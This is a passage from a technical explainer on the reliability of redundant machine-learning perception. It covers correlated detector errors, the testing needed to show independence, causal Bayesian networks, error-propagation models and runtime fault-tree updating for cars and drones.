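Networks may make the same mistakes because they share training images, labelling rules or internal layouts. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and small photographs of animals and machines. When both networks had the same training images, the correlation between their errors was about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for photographs. With separate images, it fell to about 0.58 and 0.65. Changing the layout of one network made hardly any difference.

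The researchers could also train networks to make uncorrelated errors, but this made each network less accurate. In another experiment, they gave the networks views of three-dimensional digits from different directions to simulate different sensors. This reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to treat the errors as independent.

These networks were wrong on 9% to 34% of the images, so engineers can't assume the same correlations for channels that miss 1 obstacle in 1,000. If the correlation for such channels were 0.6, adding the second camera would reduce the miss rate only from 0.001 to 0.0006.

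In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) measured the overlap between object detectors' errors on road scenes in a driving simulator, counting both missed objects and false reports as errors. For example, YOLOv8n and RT-DETR were both wrong on 9.6% of objects, and at least one was wrong on 27.5%, so their error rates add up to about 37%. Two detectors with that total but independent errors would both be wrong on at most $0.185^2 = 3.4\%$ of objects.

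| Pair of detectors | Both wrong | Most that independence allows |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, from one family | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 3.9% |

Choosing different designs helped here, unlike in the experiments with letters and photographs, but even the best pair in the table shared nearly twice as many errors as they would have if their errors were independent. All five detectors in the main comparison were wrong together on 4.4% of objects. When five cameras fed a single detector, all five results were wrong together on 9.7%. That comparison puts the cameras at a disadvantage, because Nagao and Machida judged every camera by the objects visible from the central one.

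Voting discards an object that one detector identifies correctly if the others outvote it. With five detectors, all three voting rules scored lower on a standard accuracy measure than the best single detector. With four detectors, accepting any object that at least two of them reported did slightly better than that same detector.

Language models also share errors, which matters if a company has one model draft an FMEA and another check it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

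Buying learned components from different suppliers doesn't reliably prevent shared errors. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. It also found that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors.

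### How much data it takes to show independence

Suppose an engineer wants to show with 95% confidence that the two cameras miss the same obstacle in fewer than one in a million cases. A direct test needs about 3 million cases without a joint miss, because $-\ln(0.05) \approx 3$. If the cameras' misses were independent, the engineer would only need to show that each camera misses fewer than 1 obstacle in 1,000, which takes about 3,700 cases per camera without a miss.

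Gottschalk and colleagues point out that the engineer would first have to show that the correlation is no higher than about 0.001. Showing this again takes about 3 million cases, so redundancy saves no testing unless the engineer has another reason to believe in independence.

One analysis's most favourable estimate is that a car whose perception should be safer than a human driver's would need 1.5 trillion labelled images. Using two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of just 0.01 between them would raise it to 37 billion.

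Arguments from physics can replace some of these tests. For example, they can establish that low sun doesn't dazzle a radar without the need to test 3 million cases. But such arguments cover only the conditions that somebody has thought of.

### Causal Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect variables. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. In a causal Bayesian network, the arrows run from causes to effects, so an engineer can also compute the effect of changing a variable.

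*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) compares a causal Bayesian network with a fault tree for a car with two redundant sensors. The first sensor has trouble with small or partly hidden objects, and the second with dense traffic and distant objects. The fault tree treats these four conditions as independent. In the causal network, dense traffic also makes it more likely that an object is hidden, so it makes both sensors less reliable.

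With this link, hidden objects influenced the system's misses about 30% more than in the fault tree. Dense traffic with largely hidden objects led to 32 times as many misses as light traffic with nothing hidden.

The example still understates shared errors. The published tables imply that both sensors miss the same object 1.93 times in 10,000, compared with 1.83 if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses is therefore below 0.001, far weaker than Gottschalk and colleagues measured. The example's probabilities are invented, and Gansch and colleagues leave a test with real data to future work.

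A second example shows why the direction of the arrows matters. Sunny weather makes images brighter and objects easier to detect, so bright images tend to have fewer misses. But brightening the images would raise the share of missed objects from 5.5% to 5.66%, because the good results were due to the weather. Shifting the images towards medium brightness lowers the share to 5.39%. A fault tree with independent events can't distinguish this correlation from a causal effect.

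Much of the architecture-based derivation could still work for such a network. A program could draw the arrows from the sensors to the fusion unit, because these arrows follow connections in the model. Experts would have to add the arrows between traffic, hidden objects and sensors. Gansch and colleagues prefer to have experts choose the arrows and to take the probabilities from data.

After retraining the detectors, engineers would have to measure their tables again. If the vehicle moved to another city, engineers would have to replace the tables for traffic and object sizes but could keep the detectors' tables, provided the diagram includes every condition that affects the detectors. The tables grow quickly as engineers add conditions. The first sensor's table has nine rows for two conditions with three values each, and a third such condition would increase that to 27.

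### Learning how errors spread between modules

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, estimate from recorded errors how strongly one module affects the next. In their simulated car, one module detects objects in camera images and another detects them in measurements from a laser scanner. A third module combines the results to locate the objects. The rate of location errors at time $t$ is

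$$\lambda(t) = \lambda_0 + \sum_{m}\ \sum_{t_j < t} \alpha_m\, e^{-\beta_m (t - t_j)},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the rate at which the third module makes errors of its own. Every earlier error of detector $m$, at time $t_j$, raises the rate by $\alpha_m$, and the effect fades at a speed set by $\beta_m$. If both parameters are 0.3 per second, one missed detection immediately adds 0.3 location errors per second. The effect halves every 2.3 seconds and adds up to one extra error on average.

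Pan and colleagues injected errors into the two detectors at rates based on published findings about snow, rain and fog. They fitted their model to the first 180 seconds of each 200-second run and used it to predict the number of errors in the last 20. Its predictions were about as good as those of simpler models without propagation when the weather was constant, and clearly better when the bad weather came and went.

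Unlike a fault tree, the method adds up the effects of the two detectors, so it can't represent a fusion unit that fails only when both reports are missing. It also assumes that parallel modules make independent errors once the weather is given. This allows for shared errors caused by known weather, but not for a weakness that two networks learned from the same images. The injected errors can't test this assumption because the simulator generated them at random instead of taking them from real networks.

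Only the order of the modules still comes from the architecture. The fitted parameters replace the written failure logic, so engineers would have to re-estimate them for each release and each operating environment.

### Updating a fault tree during operation

A program can update the fault tree while the system is running instead of fixing one probability in advance. *SafeDrones* (Aslansefat, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2022), by a group that includes two developers of HiP-HOPS, does this for a drone. The method links basic events to readings such as battery level, processor temperature and motor status, and during the flight it recalculates the probability of failure. With its settings, a processor's expected life falls from 1,000 hours at 29 °C to about 250 hours at 70 °C.

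In one test, a drone inspected power-line poles for 750 seconds without a fault. The estimated probability of failure stayed below 0.9, the threshold for an emergency landing. A real operator would presumably choose a much lower threshold.

The derivation still works unchanged in SafeDrones, because the structure of the tree stays the same and only the probabilities change. However, the drone found the poles with a neural network, and the small tree that Aslansefat and colleagues use to explain the method has no event for missing a pole. Its three basic events cover the battery, the processor and the propulsion.

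An engineer could add an event for the network's mistakes and connect it to a monitor. SESAME discusses two candidate monitors, SafeML and uncertainty wrappers. SafeML compares the statistical distribution of operational data with that of the training data, and a large difference means the measured accuracy may no longer apply. An uncertainty wrapper surrounds the trained model and estimates how likely each output is to be wrong in the current circumstances.

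A fault tree needs probabilities, so it cannot use a statistical distance directly. Ferreira and colleagues want to judge monitors by how well they detect wrong outputs, because an input's familiarity does not always show whether it is safe. A wrapper also cannot simply pass on the network's own confidence score, because that score may be too high.

Good estimates of the error probability in each scene would partly solve the problem of shared errors. In the example where 1% of obstacles are hard to see, wrappers that detected these obstacles would give each network an error probability of 0.1 in those scenes. The fault tree would multiply the two probabilities to get 0.01, and averaging over all scenes would give the correct 0.0001. If the wrappers used only the average error rate of 0.001, the tree would return 0.000001 for every scene.

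With either monitor, a program could still generate the tree from the architecture, but engineers would have to fit the monitors to each new network and check them with labelled data from where the vehicle drives.

### When a better network makes the system worse

Suppose a new release halves the error rate of both camera networks to 0.0005. Both suppliers used the same set of extra training images, however, and the correlation between the misses rose from 0.1 to 0.3. The probability that both miss is now

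$$0.0005^2 + 0.3 \times 0.0005 \times 0.9995 \approx 0.00015,$$

which is about 50% higher than before, although each network has improved. Separate tests of the two networks would show only the improvement. The minimal cut set is still {A, B}, and multiplying the new error rates gives 0.00000025, a quarter of the old estimate.

The generated tree still shows that the two cameras are the only protection against a missed obstacle. To estimate the probability of that cut set, engineers have to test both networks on the same scenes, count the obstacles that both miss, and repeat the test for each release and operating environment.
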